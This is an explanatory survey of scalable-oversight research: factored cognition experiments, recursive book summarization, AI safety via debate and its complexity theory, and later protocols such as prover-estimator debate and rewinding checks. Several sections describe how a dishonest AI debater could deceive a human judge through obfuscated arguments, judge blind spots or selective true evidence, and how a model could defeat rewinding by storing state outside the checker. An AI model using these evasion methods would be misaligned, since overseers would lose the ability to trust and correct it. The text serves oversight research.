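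The model learned all five puzzles without seeing the right answers, and took only modestly more training steps than a model that did see them. It needed about twice as much computation per question. It also needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training took tens of millions of labeled answers. So a person might be able to teach a model how to split problems with a small fraction of the examples needed to teach it the answers.

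But a short program written for each puzzle did the splitting, and correct answers to the most basic questions were supplied automatically, so no person took part. The experiment shows that the training loop can work when the task splits perfectly and the smallest parts contain no errors. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

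Ought (2020), a research organization that studied factored cognition, ran an experiment in which the "experts" were people who had read a whole film review by Roger Ebert. One expert made a claim about the review that was very likely true or very likely false, and argued for it with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

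The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw a claim with no argument were 55 percent accurate, which was no better than chance. Accuracy was 65 percent when quotations directly supported the claim, and 69 percent when smaller claims linked the quotations to it. With the fullest arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones.

Those figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the results, and chose them separately for each type of argument. Under two other reasonable rules, the accuracy of the fullest arguments fell to 59 and 55 percent. The judges disagreed widely and on average leaned toward believing claims, including false ones, though Ought had expected that using several judges per step would smooth out occasional errors. The rule that worked best came close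 to letting the most skeptical judge decide each step, and averaging would have let more false claims through. This is the weakness described in the table's last row, and it appeared in arguments with about four steps, far fewer than 64.

Ought also looked at why false claims got through. Under one of the less favorable rules, nine did, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing key evidence, which is easy to do when grading an argument one step at a time. For example, one argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The reviewer was pleased that the film was spreading, but the reason was its artistic treatment of history. Every quotation in the argument was real, and the expert rebutting it had no single quotation that showed what was missing.

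### Summarizing books

OpenAI tried decomposition on a larger task with real human feedback. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, although the model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level. They judged each attempt only against the passage or summaries it was based on, so they never had to read the book. Without splitting the books, each piece of training data would have cost more than 50 times as much.

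For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen. They paid two people to read each book, write a summary and rate the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 percent scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the human average was well above the model's. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. Its best-rated summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* covered the health care law and the raid on Osama bin Laden, but left out his childhood and family.

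The whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulated from level to level. Someone who had seen only the ratings of the parts would have overestimated the quality of the whole-book summaries. Training on the full tree did no better than training on the first small branch, so the extra feedback on the upper levels helped little.

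Other errors came from the split. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A judge who saw only that passage might well have approved this reading. But the tree made some mistakes easier to trace, because a person could follow a doubtful statement down to the original text.

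Current models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody needs this method for books any more. But both kinds of error could affect any task that is still too large to judge whole. In 2026, researchers returned to splitting and tested giving people subtasks.

### Whether insight can be split

Critics of factored cognition argue that some understanding comes only from holding many details in mind at once. Wu and colleagues gave the example of a novel in which resentment builds through dozens of small slights. Each slight is too minor to appear in a chapter summary, so the theme is missing from the final summary. Ought found the same problem with reviews that conveyed admiration through two paragraphs of description without stating it. Someone who reads the whole tram report might notice that its passenger forecast and budget assume different routes, but twenty people who each read one chapter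 would not.

One reply is that people who think alone also work in pieces. Someone who spends a year on a problem takes up one question at a time and uses each answer to choose the next, which iterated amplification also allows. But the person working alone keeps a sense of the whole problem in memory, while a helper who starts fresh knows only what somebody has written down. So the method depends on whether people and models can write down what they understand briefly enough to pass it on.

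Christiano and colleagues replied that the split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10 percent better than one, the model can still learn from them, and the copies can work one after another when a task can't run in parallel. The trained model may also learn to treat the problem as a whole, even though its training data came from pieces. They pointed out that organizations often outperform individuals, but a good engineering firm employs people who have spent decades on bridges and remember them, which weakens the comparison. Ten copies may also do no better than one if a problem needs one large insight.

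A better reply is that people may be able to check an insight in pieces even if nobody could have reached it that way. A mathematician may find a proof suddenly, and others can still check it line by line. This is a reason to prefer recursive reward modeling and step grading over amplification, since with those methods the model supplies the insight and people only evaluate the result. Checking in pieces works for proofs because every step is written down. It helps less with the tram report, where the most serious fault may be an omitted question.

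### Christiano's view in 2026

People who study scalable oversight still disagree about how hard it is to align superhuman AI. At a conference in August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that current human institutions could not do it. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of the debate method, signaled strong disagreement, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026).

Christiano, who helped invent both RLHF and iterated amplification, said in a Toronto lecture on November 9 that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary band-aid. Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and he said in its announcement that alignment "remains a difficult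 technical problem". His takeover estimate reflects the speed of AI development and what governments might do about it, so it doesn't measure how well decomposition or any other single method works.

He spoke about methods more directly in an interview a week later. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarized his view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution while AI is improving very rapidly. Somebody would then have to check that solution under great time pressure. In 2022, Christiano had expected such checking to be much easier than the research itself.

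## Debate between two models before a weaker judge

When a task is split into parts, people still have to check every part. In debate, a second AI system looks for the part that is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), after coming across it while trying to understand iterated amplification better.

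### How a debate works

The simplest version has a human judge and two AI debaters, whom Irving and colleagues call Alice and Bob. Each debater answers the same question, and then they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most useful true information. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater gains exactly what the other loses. Rewarding both for seeming honest would be riskier, because they could earn the reward by agreeing on a lie.

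Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply left that would change the judge's mind. The debaters have followed a single line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones, without listing everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali. If Alice switches to Hawaii partway through, she loses, because Bali was still a good reply to her original answer of Alaska.

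The rules differ from those of a courtroom or a debating club. Neither debater has to defend an assigned side, and both may give the same answer. One refuted point is enough to lose, even if the debater's other points are convincing. Irving and colleagues expected that judges might find this unnatural and need explicit instructions.

Alice and Bob can be copies of one model that trains by debating itself, much as Go programs improve by playing themselves. People don't have to judge every training debate, because a second model can learn to predict their verdicts, like the reward model in RLHF. After training, the model can answer questions without debating.

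### Why a lie should be hard to defend

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as a claim to test in each setting, but their example of counting prime numbers shows why it might be true.

In a small version of the example, Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count them all. Alice has to split her total between two ranges, Bob disputes the count for one of them, and Alice then has to split that count the same way.

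| Alice's claim | Range that Bob disputes |
|---|---|
| 15 primes from 1 to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100 | 51 to 100 |
| 6 from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100 | 76 to 100 |
| 2 from 76 to 88 and 3 from 89 to 100 | 89 to 100 |
| 2 from 89 to 94 and 1 from 95 to 100 | 89 to 94 |
| 2 from 89 to 91 and none from 92 to 94 | 89 to 91 |
| 1 from 89 to 90, and 91 is prime | 91 |

The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, so Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the extra prime in another range, but her counts have to add up to her total, so at least one count is wrong every time she splits. If she had said 25 and split it truthfully, Bob would have had nothing false to dispute.

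Each round halves the range, so the debate stays short even when the count is enormous. About 1,000 rounds would be enough for all numbers of up to 300 digits. Nobody could count the primes in that range one by one, but a judge with an ordinary computer could follow the debate and test whether the last number is prime.

In iterated amplification, a person has to think of subquestions that would expose a mistake. Here Bob finds them, which helps when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to pick the right one.

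### From NP to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about which questions a debate can settle. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, the formal meaning of "quickly" in the definition of NP. If a single prover supplies an answer for the program to check, the program can settle the problems in NP. They compared this to ordinary reinforcement learning, where people only have to recognize good results.

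It is harder to show that the first player can force a win from some position in the board game Go. Showing the judge one good move isn't enough, because the player also needs a good answer to every reply. If *q* is the position, the *x*'s are Alice's moves, the *y*'s are Bob's and *H* is the judge, Alice can force a win when

$$\exists x_1\,\forall y_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall y_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots) = 1$$

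In words, Alice has a first move such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a second move, and so on, until the judge declares her the winner. The judge doesn't have to explore these possibilities, because two perfect players can play a single game and a beginner who knows the rules can count the score at the end. Each additional turn lets the judge settle more complicated questions.

| Who speaks | A question the judge can settle | Class |
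|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Does this filled-in grid obey the rules of Sudoku? | P |
| Alice, once | Does this Sudoku have a solution? | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | Is there a plan that no single objection defeats? | Σ₂P, a class that contains NP |
| Alice and Bob in turn, with more turns for larger questions | Can the first player force a win in Go, if the game has a turn limit? | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try every possible proof in turn, reusing the same memory. According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly over a polynomial number of turns.

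A judge can settle a dispute about a computation too long to check if the debaters repeatedly halve the part in dispute. A computer whose entire state fits in 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so it can run for about 10³⁰ steps before it must stop or repeat itself. Checking them all at a billion steps per second would take 40 trillion years. In a debate, Alice states the result and the computer's state at the halfway point. If the result is false, at least one half of the run must contain an error, and Bob picks that half. Alice then states the midpoint of that half. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

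Debates of this kind can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins by trying every possible debate in turn, with only enough memory for one debate at a time.

Irving and colleagues applied older mathematics to the training of AI. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a limited judge and all-powerful provers to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines, theoretical computers that solve problems like the Go question. It also cites a 1997 model with two competing provers.

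Computer scientists widely suspect that PSPACE is larger than NP, but they haven't proved it. If the two were equal, one prover could in principle convince the judge of anything that two debaters could. Even whether P differs from NP is still open, though in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the algebraic version has been considered a warmup for the real problem since the late 1970s.

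A judge who asks random questions needs only one untrusted prover to check the answer to any PSPACE problem, a 1992 result known as IP = PSPACE. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this works only for tasks with a precise mathematical definition, and human judgment has no known formula. A model can ask people whether a contract clause is fair and learn their answer, but it can't inspect the rule that produced the answer. When a computation relies on a black box like this, the single-prover theorem can fail, while debate still works. This is the best theoretical reason to have two debaters, since tasks with precise definitions need human feedback least.

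### Recognizing digits from a few pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. The researchers trained it in advance on randomly chosen pixels from the written digit. Two debaters, who saw the whole image, took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

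OpenAI's 2018 announcement, *AI safety via debate*, describes a debate game about a picture of a 5. The dishonest debater claimed it was a 6 and revealed pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest debater revealed pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none, and the judge chose 5. OpenAI's explanation is that a picture is likely to contain more pixels that support the truth than support a lie.

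In the main version, each debater named a digit before the game and the judge chose between those two. In a harder version, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels, ten digits | With debaters, ten digits | With debaters, two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

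When the judge had to choose among all ten digits, debate raised its accuracy over random pixels by 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. Those are good results, considering that an opponent trying to mislead the judge chose half of the pixels. The usual summary, that debate raised accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent, overstates the gain because it compares a ten-digit test without debate to an easier two-digit test with debate. The researchers didn't report how the judge would do with random pixels and only two choices. The two-digit test was strict in one way, though, since the researchers tried all nine possible lies for each picture and gave the liar the win if any of them worked.

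With six pixels and ten digits, the honest debater won 81.5 percent of games when moving second but only 67.4 percent when moving first. In the two-digit version, most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. This may be because the rules didn't let debaters reveal black background, so the honest debater couldn't expose the lie by showing a black spot where an 8 should have a line.

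Each debater was a search program rather than a trained model. Before each move, it tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to score them, so the play was close to the perfect play that the theorem assumes. The debaters also couldn't lie about a pixel, whereas a debater who uses words can make up evidence. The experiment therefore shows that honesty can have an advantage when a judge sees a small amount of true evidence, but it doesn't show that people can judge arguments.

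Staff at OpenAI informally tried a version with people in all the roles. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and could tell the judge anything about it, but each could reveal only one pixel. If the honest debater pointed out a cat's green eye, the liar might say that it was a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest debater would reply that grass would also be green just above or below that spot. Eventually they would disagree about the color of one pixel, and the honest debater would reveal it. The honest side tended to win, and OpenAI usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask questions to give the liar a fair chance, because it is hard to invent a detailed lie quickly.

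### Cross-examination

A liar in a longer debate can avoid defeat by being vague. Suppose Alice defends her count of 26 primes by saying that there are 15 up to 47 and 11 between 47 and 100. If Bob disputes the first number, she lists 15 primes ending with 47. If he disputes the second, she lists 11 primes starting with 47. She has counted 47 twice, but each half looks right when the judge examines it alone.

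Cross-examination lets Bob question a separate copy of Alice that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. He asks whether "between 47 and 100" includes 47. The copy doesn't know which half he plans to dispute, so it can't tailor its answer to defend that half. If it says yes, Bob can show that the ranges overlap. If it says no, the second count is one too high. This is hard to arrange with human experts but easy with AI, because developers can run a second copy of the model or delete the later messages from its input.

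Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras write that, in the idealized theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a class of problems called NEXP, a result they credit to 2020 work by Barnes and Christiano. Even a proof that the answer to a NEXP problem is "yes" can be exponentially long, so a judge couldn't read it.

The 2023 paper also gives a simpler procedure. Alice writes out her whole computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A step can be a human judgment. In one of the paper's examples, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, following a written plan and recording the reason for every decision. Bob reads all of it and objects to one decision, such as leaving out a study because its methods were flawed. People then have to judge only that study.

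### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of a debate the judge must read. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, in the debate or the original input, to be sure of the right verdict.

The main example is a circuit, a network of simple gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final answer is false, at least one output she wrote must be wrong for that gate's inputs, because if every gate were right, the final answer would be too. Bob names such a gate, and the judge checks it. If Alice wrote that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 gave 1, she loses.

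For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge reads

- 20 bits for the number of the gate that Bob names, since 20 bits can distinguish 2²⁰ gates
- 1 bit for the output that Alice wrote for that gate
- 2 bits for the gate's inputs

That makes 23 bits, fewer than it takes to store three letters of ordinary text. In general,

$$\text{bits the judge must read} \le \log_2(\text{number of gates}) + 3$$

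Checking every gate in the circuit at one per second would take 12 days. If the circuit doubles in size, the judge has to read only one more bit.

This procedure requires Alice to write out the whole computation, which is impossible if it has 10³⁰ steps. But the debaters can first hold an ordinary debate by halving, which a polynomial-time judge could follow. Alice then writes out the calculation that the judge would have done to reach a verdict, and Bob looks for an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this method to prove that, for any problem that efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's size.

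No method can do much better when every bit of the input can affect the answer. A judge who reads *k* bits, using each one to decide where to look next, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ places across all possible debates. To be able to reach any of a million input bits, the judge must read about 20 bits.

The formula gives 43 bits as the amount a judge needs for a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates. That is more than the 20 or so that Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is, but it is still very few. It matters more that counting bits leaves out the work of understanding them. The judge must already know what kind of gate Bob has named and how it connects to the others. In the caffeine review, someone may have to spend an afternoon reading a study to settle a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between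 real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

### What the theory assumes

The debaters in these theorems have unlimited computing power, so they can always tell which half of a false claim is wrong, even if that means counting all the primes with up to 300 digits. Li and colleagues note that the guarantee in the 2018 proposal applies only to such debaters. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw, a problem known as obfuscated arguments.

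The theorems also assume perfect play, which training may not produce. Irving and colleagues described a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, so one can start lying again and win for a while. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents this.

The theory assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. This assumption is reasonable for a program that adds numbers or checks a logic gate, but less so for a person following an argument about unfamiliar ideas. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. One debater names the first faulty line, and the two debaters narrow the dispute to one small inference. If both accept the premises, the judge may be able to tell that the conclusion follows from them without knowing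 what the terms mean. But Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

Finally, the theory assumes that every question has one correct answer. But whether a city should build a tram line depends partly on how people weigh shorter journeys against years of construction. Random events cause a similar problem. If Alice simulates next month's weather, she can choose the chance events so that each step is plausible but the outcome is very unlikely, and Bob has no single wrong step to point to. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by having each debater supply a random number and combining the two, so that neither debater controls the result.

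For questions without a clear answer, Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits not knowing and can defend that position. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. To rebut her, Bob would have to name an advantage of one place that nothing about the other offsets. If debaters could always win by saying they don't know, debate would be useless, but developers would at least notice the problem. They might miss a confident answer to a question nobody can answer if the opponent fails to show that it is unanswerable.

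## Debate theory when debaters are limited and judges make mistakes

The 2018 theorems hold only if the honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated physics problems, dishonest debaters could make the flaw very hard to find.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems about such things as icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They wanted judges who could follow an argument but would find the problems hard, so each judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. When dishonest debaters found ways to be vague and evasive, they tightened the rules, for instance by adding cross-examination. They found no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which nearly every step is right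 and neither debater knows which step is wrong.

A liar can build such an argument by a simple recipe. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Alice defends a false statement F by claiming that A is true and that if A is true, then F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. Bob knows this, but he can only guess which one is false because nobody can settle whether A is true. Alice then defends each claim the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle, and now has four claims, one of which is false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, still with only one false. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has a 95 percent chance of finding nothing wrong.

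An honest argument of the same length looks much the same to the judge. A dishonest Bob can say that it must contain a mistake, though he can't say where, and a judge who checks 50 steps will again find nothing wrong. Barnes and Christiano sketched honest arguments for two of the physics problems, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. The two sides' confidence in an individual claim never differed by more than about 100 percent versus 96 percent. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

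Sometimes Bob can't find the flaw in Alice's argument because doing so would require solving a hard mathematical problem. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller primes, but nobody has published them. Suppose Alice says it has no smaller prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob can prove her wrong with a quick test. But if he could reliably tell which side of X to dispute, he could keep moving X until he found a factor, and finding one is thought to be practically impossible. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a careful judge, since Bob can explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They saw nothing similar that would alert a judge in the physics debates, and believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every problem they had studied.

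One problem is that experts often can't put their reasons into steps a layperson can check. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that an approach is wrong, but the judge has no way to test that feeling. There is little evidence about how often this would matter, however. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and Irving has said that later experiments on scalable oversight were too underpowered to detect the problem.

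Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a debate either when the argument is short enough for the debaters to search all of it, or when it is robust, meaning that the conclusion can be wrong only if many steps are wrong. The same limit applies to iterated amplification, because a person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer reliably.

### Writing out every step

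Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 method illustrated earlier with a review of caffeine research, avoids the problem because Alice has to write out every step before Bob objects to one, so she can't hide a flaw in an unwritten part of the argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that the honest debater needs only slightly more computing than the task takes, even if the liar uses far more. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the task is.

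That number can still be enormous. People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so one version of the protocol has Alice state the probability that a person would say yes. If Bob disputes her figure, the judge estimates it by asking the question many times. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate this version with its constants. If *K* measures how strongly the final answer reacts to small errors in the probabilities, then

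$$\text{judgments needed} = 192\,d^2 \ln 100, \qquad d = 150K$$

For *K* = 1, that is about 20 million human judgments to settle one dispute. Researchers usually choose such constants to make a proof work, so a practical version might need far fewer. Still, the number of judgments could be too large to collect, even though it doesn't grow with the task.

The method also requires that the task consist of steps people can judge, and that the AI be able to write them all out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 paper, explains that writing out every step may be too much work, because a model may have learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem in far fewer steps than it would need to explain the solution to a person.

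Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain, so the full explanation has a million steps. A debate could use only 2,000 steps if Alice wrote out the model's 1,000 steps, Bob chose one, and Alice explained just that one. But if neither debater can check the explanation of a step without writing it out, Alice can give a false answer for one step, and Bob won't know which to choose without going through all million steps.

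The follow-up suggests letting Bob challenge Alice to solve similar problems in which he has secretly planted a solution. If she can't, the judge has reason to doubt that she solved the original ones. This works for some kinds of problems but not others.

### Letting Bob give odds

In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true, without having to find the flaw. Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches a claim a person can judge.

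This removes the advantage Alice had with her 1,024 claims. Bob can say that each claim has a 99.9 percent chance of being true, which is the best estimate anyone can give without knowing which one is false. Alice doesn't know either, so she can't pick out a probability that is badly wrong.

The protocol requires a stable argument, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An argument that fails if any one of 1,024 claims is false doesn't qualify. According to Irving, Alice must also know how to answer the claims correctly. The protocol therefore protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but an honest Alice can't use it to win if her only argument for the truth is fragile.

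Li and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so training could still leave the debaters dishonest on a small fraction of them. Bob also has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy, but that reply may depend in a complicated way on how Alice lies. That makes training harder, because each debater has to keep adjusting to the other.

### Checking one paper out of 99

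In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that removes both weaknesses. Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he follows a fixed rule to pick one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate moves on to that claim.

Their example is an AI system that does social science research and has to justify a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees in advance that the assumption is acceptable if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 qualify. If most do not, at most 49 qualify, so she must have misdescribed at least 17. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of catching her, or slightly more than a quarter. Ten such checks would catch her about 95 percent of the time.

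If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single mistake could overturn the result. Bob might have to check all 50, so the rules let him reject the argument.

Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. To calculate it, Bob gives each paper a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more. Any set of mistakes *B* large enough to overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight that satisfies this condition is

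$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every such } B$$

When Alice cites 66 papers, 17 mistakes would overturn her majority. Bob can give each cited paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If he picks papers in proportion to their weights, his chance of finding a misdescribed paper is at least 1/ρ.

| What Alice claims | Mistakes needed to overturn it | ρ | Bob's chance with one check |
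|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 agree, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 agree, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 agree, and all 99 must | 1 | 99 | 1% |

Bob needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the papers, not whether any of them is sound. His strategy works on every question, whatever Alice does, and an honest Alice with a robust argument always wins.

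The last row of the table is a problem for mathematics and software, where a conclusion often depends on every step. If a proof has 1,024 steps and needs them all, ρ is 1,024, and random checks save no work over reading the whole proof. The majority rule is vulnerable to errors that many papers share. If 60 papers copied the same faulty data, Alice's claim looks robust only as long as the people who examine each paper notice the fault. Li and colleagues assume that people ultimately judge the matter correctly.

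### The cost of several levels

A single paper may itself be too much for a person to judge, so Alice splits the claim about that paper into smaller claims, and so on. If the debate has *d* levels, each with sensitivity ρ, Bob has to pick a false claim at every level to catch her. His chance of doing so in one debate is at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^d$$

He can make up for a low chance of catching a lie by repeating the debate. The table assumes that every claim splits into 99 and that ρ is 4. It compares the number of final claims in the whole tree with the average number of debates needed to catch a lie once.

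| Levels | Claims at the bottom of the tree | Debates needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | 1,024 |
| 10 | 90 billion billion | 1 million |

To have a 95 percent chance of catching the lie, Bob needs about three times the number of debates in the last column. Each debate ends with one human judgment, so three levels would take about 190 judgments, which a research team could manage, but ten levels would take three million.

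Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. If a judge may be wrong with probability at most ε, the number of human judgments *m* must satisfy

$$m \ge (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

With three levels, ρ = 4 and a 5 percent error rate, the minimum is 58, even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the whole tree of claims. The proof assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different and that the judge is a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that a protocol could get around the limit by looking inside human judgment.

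### Rewinding a single model

Everything so far relies on an honest opponent. If Alice lies and Bob lets her, the judge never hears about the flaw. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (October 2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues object that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models can be trusted. Their protocol needs only one model, which may be dishonest. It relies on developers' ability to save an AI model's state and restore it later.

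Alice first works out a full record of her computation, including a prediction of every human judgment it uses, but doesn't send it. The checker, a computer program, then saves her state. It asks for one entry, restores her to the saved state and asks for another. Alice doesn't remember the earlier question, so she can't adjust her answers to make them agree. The checker uses a few entries to test whether the record is consistent, then compares some of the predictions with real human judgments.

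A few comparisons are enough only if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human judgments change. If a robust result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of Alice's predictions must be wrong, so the checker can expect to find a wrong one after about 1/ε comparisons. The majority of 66 papers out of 99 would still be a majority after 16 mistakes, so ε is about 16 percent. Li and colleagues impose a similar condition, and Guan and colleagues need it for the same reason.

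In the main theorem, an honest model always convinces the checker, and a dishonest one convinces it at most a third of the time. Five independent runs would reduce that limit to one in 243. Guan and colleagues also built the protocol and tested it on computations that consulted an image classifier up to 67 million times, with the classifier standing in for the human judge. The checker typically consulted the classifier about 76 times and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. Checking was faster than repeating the computation only above about seven million consultations, and it took an eighth of the time at the largest size.

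The guarantee fails if Alice can store anything anywhere the checker doesn't rewind. A model that can write to an outside file or message another model could save a record of the earlier questions. Developers would have to disable the tools that make many AI agents useful, at least during the check.

### Judges with blind spots

These protocols need very few decisions from the judge, so each decision matters more. Suppose a judge is always wrong about the same 5 percent of claims. The judge would score about 95 percent on a random sample, but a dishonest debater can steer the debate toward the claims the judge gets wrong and might win nearly every time.

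*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that its results describe average performance and don't show how judges would do against the worst claims an opponent could find, because its debaters argued for statements the researchers had assigned. It cites Voudouris and colleagues (2026) on the worst case and on ways to protect the judge. Training should be designed for the worst case because debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

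A jury is one possible protection. If five jurors each independently misjudge a random 5 percent of claims, the majority will misjudge only 0.12 percent. But a debater who can search through a million claims would still find more than 1,000 that fool the jury, and needs only one. Choosing the jurors at random after Alice has committed to her argument would stop her from exploiting particular jurors' quirks, though she could still exploit mistakes that most people make.

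### True evidence that misleads

A judge can also reach a wrong conclusion from statements that are all true. Suppose Alice wants the city to reject the tram line and describes every tram accident of the past 50 years. Bob can't win by disputing any of the accidents, because they all happened. Barnes and Christiano saw this tactic in their debates and added a rule that lets Bob choose to debate whether Alice's claims, taken together, support her answer. He can then point out that buses had more accidents.

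Holland and colleagues argue that problems remain even when the judge reaches the right verdict. Several honest arguments may lead to the same verdict, and a debater can choose among them for other reasons. A debater who correctly shows that the tram line is affordable might pick examples that also make one construction company look good.

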